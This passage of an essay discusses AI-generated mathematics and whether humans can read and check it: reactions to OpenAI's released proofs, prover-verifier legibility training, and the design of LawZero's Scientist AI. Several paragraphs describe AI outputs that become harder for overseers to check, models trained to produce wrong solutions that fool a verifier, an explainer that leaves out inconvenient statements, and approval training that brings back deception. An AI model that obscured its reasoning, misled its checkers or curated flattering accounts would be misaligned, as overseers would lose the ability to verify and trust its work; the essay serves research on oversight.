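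The manuscripts vary a lot in readability. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that a senior mathematician looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI garbage, though Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at cited other people's work better, Infobae reports. Other researchers found nonsensical explanations and formulas, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. People edited at least one manuscript, the paper on the Riemann zeta function, for readability before its release. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University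 wrote that a human would have won an instant Fields Medal for the Riemann result, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

Nobody could survey the whole release in its first weeks, and some researchers think it could take years to validate. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, sorts 103 of the families by subject and marks those with Lean proofs. This helps a little by showing specialists which few papers to read first. The Yang–Mills proof alone, at 1,147 pages, is too long for most readers. A committee of five physicists held it back for about a month before releasing it. Woit complains in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the committee's assessments of the main result mostly just check that the Lean code matches the claims in words.

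Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true, so that they can use the idea elsewhere. Many doubt that these papers will explain this. More than two dozen Fields medallists had already warned in an open letter that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that the group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI called the release the start of a process and said people would need time to fit the work into what they already know. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the families. It has promised better exposition in future and money for workshops to help people understand the results.

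There are some hopeful signs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the company's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, published as a single result in May 2026, led to further work by others within months. This is the company's own account, but it suggests that people can absorb machine proofs if they get one at a time. Within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to turn it into readable documents. In late November, OpenAI and Anthropic independently published proofs of a 1979 conjecture about which formulas are hard to compute. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that several of the new results share a framework from the geometry of tensors, which are generalisations of matrices. People who learned that framework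 could use it to understand more than one of the proofs. Three independent checking programs have confirmed Anthropic's proof, but no full review by human experts was public at the time of the report.

The model behind the 722 manuscripts was not a Scientist AI, and a system that preferred short explanations might write better papers. But mathematics is the easiest field in which to check a machine's work. A theory of a disease would have no equivalent of Lean, so readers would have to rely much more on understanding it.

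### Training for legibility

Bad writing of this kind may partly result from how engineers train models. An argument is legible if a competent person can read it and check it step by step. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tested how legibility changed when they trained a language model on school-level maths problems and rewarded only correct answers. The model's answers improved, but people with limited time found it harder to judge whether its solutions were correct.

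The researchers then added a smaller model, the verifier, to judge the solutions. They rewarded the main model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted. In other rounds they rewarded it for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted, so that the verifier could be trained to catch mistakes. People found the resulting solutions easier to check, although the model's answers improved less than they did under training for correctness alone. It is encouraging that a weak checker was enough to make a stronger model's work clearer to people. But school problems have short solutions and known answers, so the result may not carry over to a proof of 1,147 pages.

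Scientist AI is trained to give accurate probabilities, and that objective doesn't measure how easily a person can follow an explanation. The system would at least have to write its latent statements in sentences. Bengio and colleagues also want to force explanations to have "internal coherence", which they measure by how probable the statements are together. But statements can be jointly probable and still be tedious, badly ordered or full of unfamiliar terms.

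LawZero could try training with a verifier like Kirchner's. In the 2026 design, it would make most sense to train only the Explainer this way, since the Explainer cannot directly raise the probability of a claim. It could still leave out a relevant statement that was hard to explain, so readers might get a clearer account that makes the world seem simpler than it is. Training the Explainer on real users' approval instead would bring back the risk of deception.

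### Olah's forecast

Olah's prediction about the interpretability of networks also bears on stated theories. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* reports his view that very simple models are easy to interpret. Linear regression, for example, just gives each input a coefficient. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts get crisper. Olah had found InceptionV1, an image network, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to roughly human-level performance, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become increasingly alien.

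This was a hypothesis from 2019, based on evidence from a few image networks. Later work complicates it, because superposition can make clear concepts hard to find even in capable networks. Whether a concept seems alien also depends on the reader, as with the sines and cosines in the addition network.

Readers of OpenAI's manuscripts complain more about poor writing, mismatched proofs and sheer quantity than about crisp ideas they cannot grasp, so the trouble so far does not look like Olah's last stage. Better training and editing could fix much of it. People would need longer, perhaps years, to learn truly unfamiliar concepts, as they did with earlier parts of mathematics.

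If Olah is right, both proposals would encounter the same concepts. A reader using microscope AI would find a clear pattern in the activations but have no word for it. Scientist AI would have to give her a definition, which she could at least look up and question. That is an advantage if the concept has a reasonably short definition. If it doesn't, microscope AI might be the only way to notice that the concept exists.

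Hubinger suspected that the fall in interpretability at the end of Olah's curve was an artefact of using a human overseer, and that an "amplified" overseer, such as a person working with AI assistants, might keep up for longer. This seems likely for checking theories, since mathematicians already let Lean check steps they have never read. It is less clear that AI assistants would keep theories intelligible. An assistant that foresees the consequences of a theory can tell a biologist what will happen if she blocks a protein, but she would be relying on its forecast without understanding the reasoning behind it.
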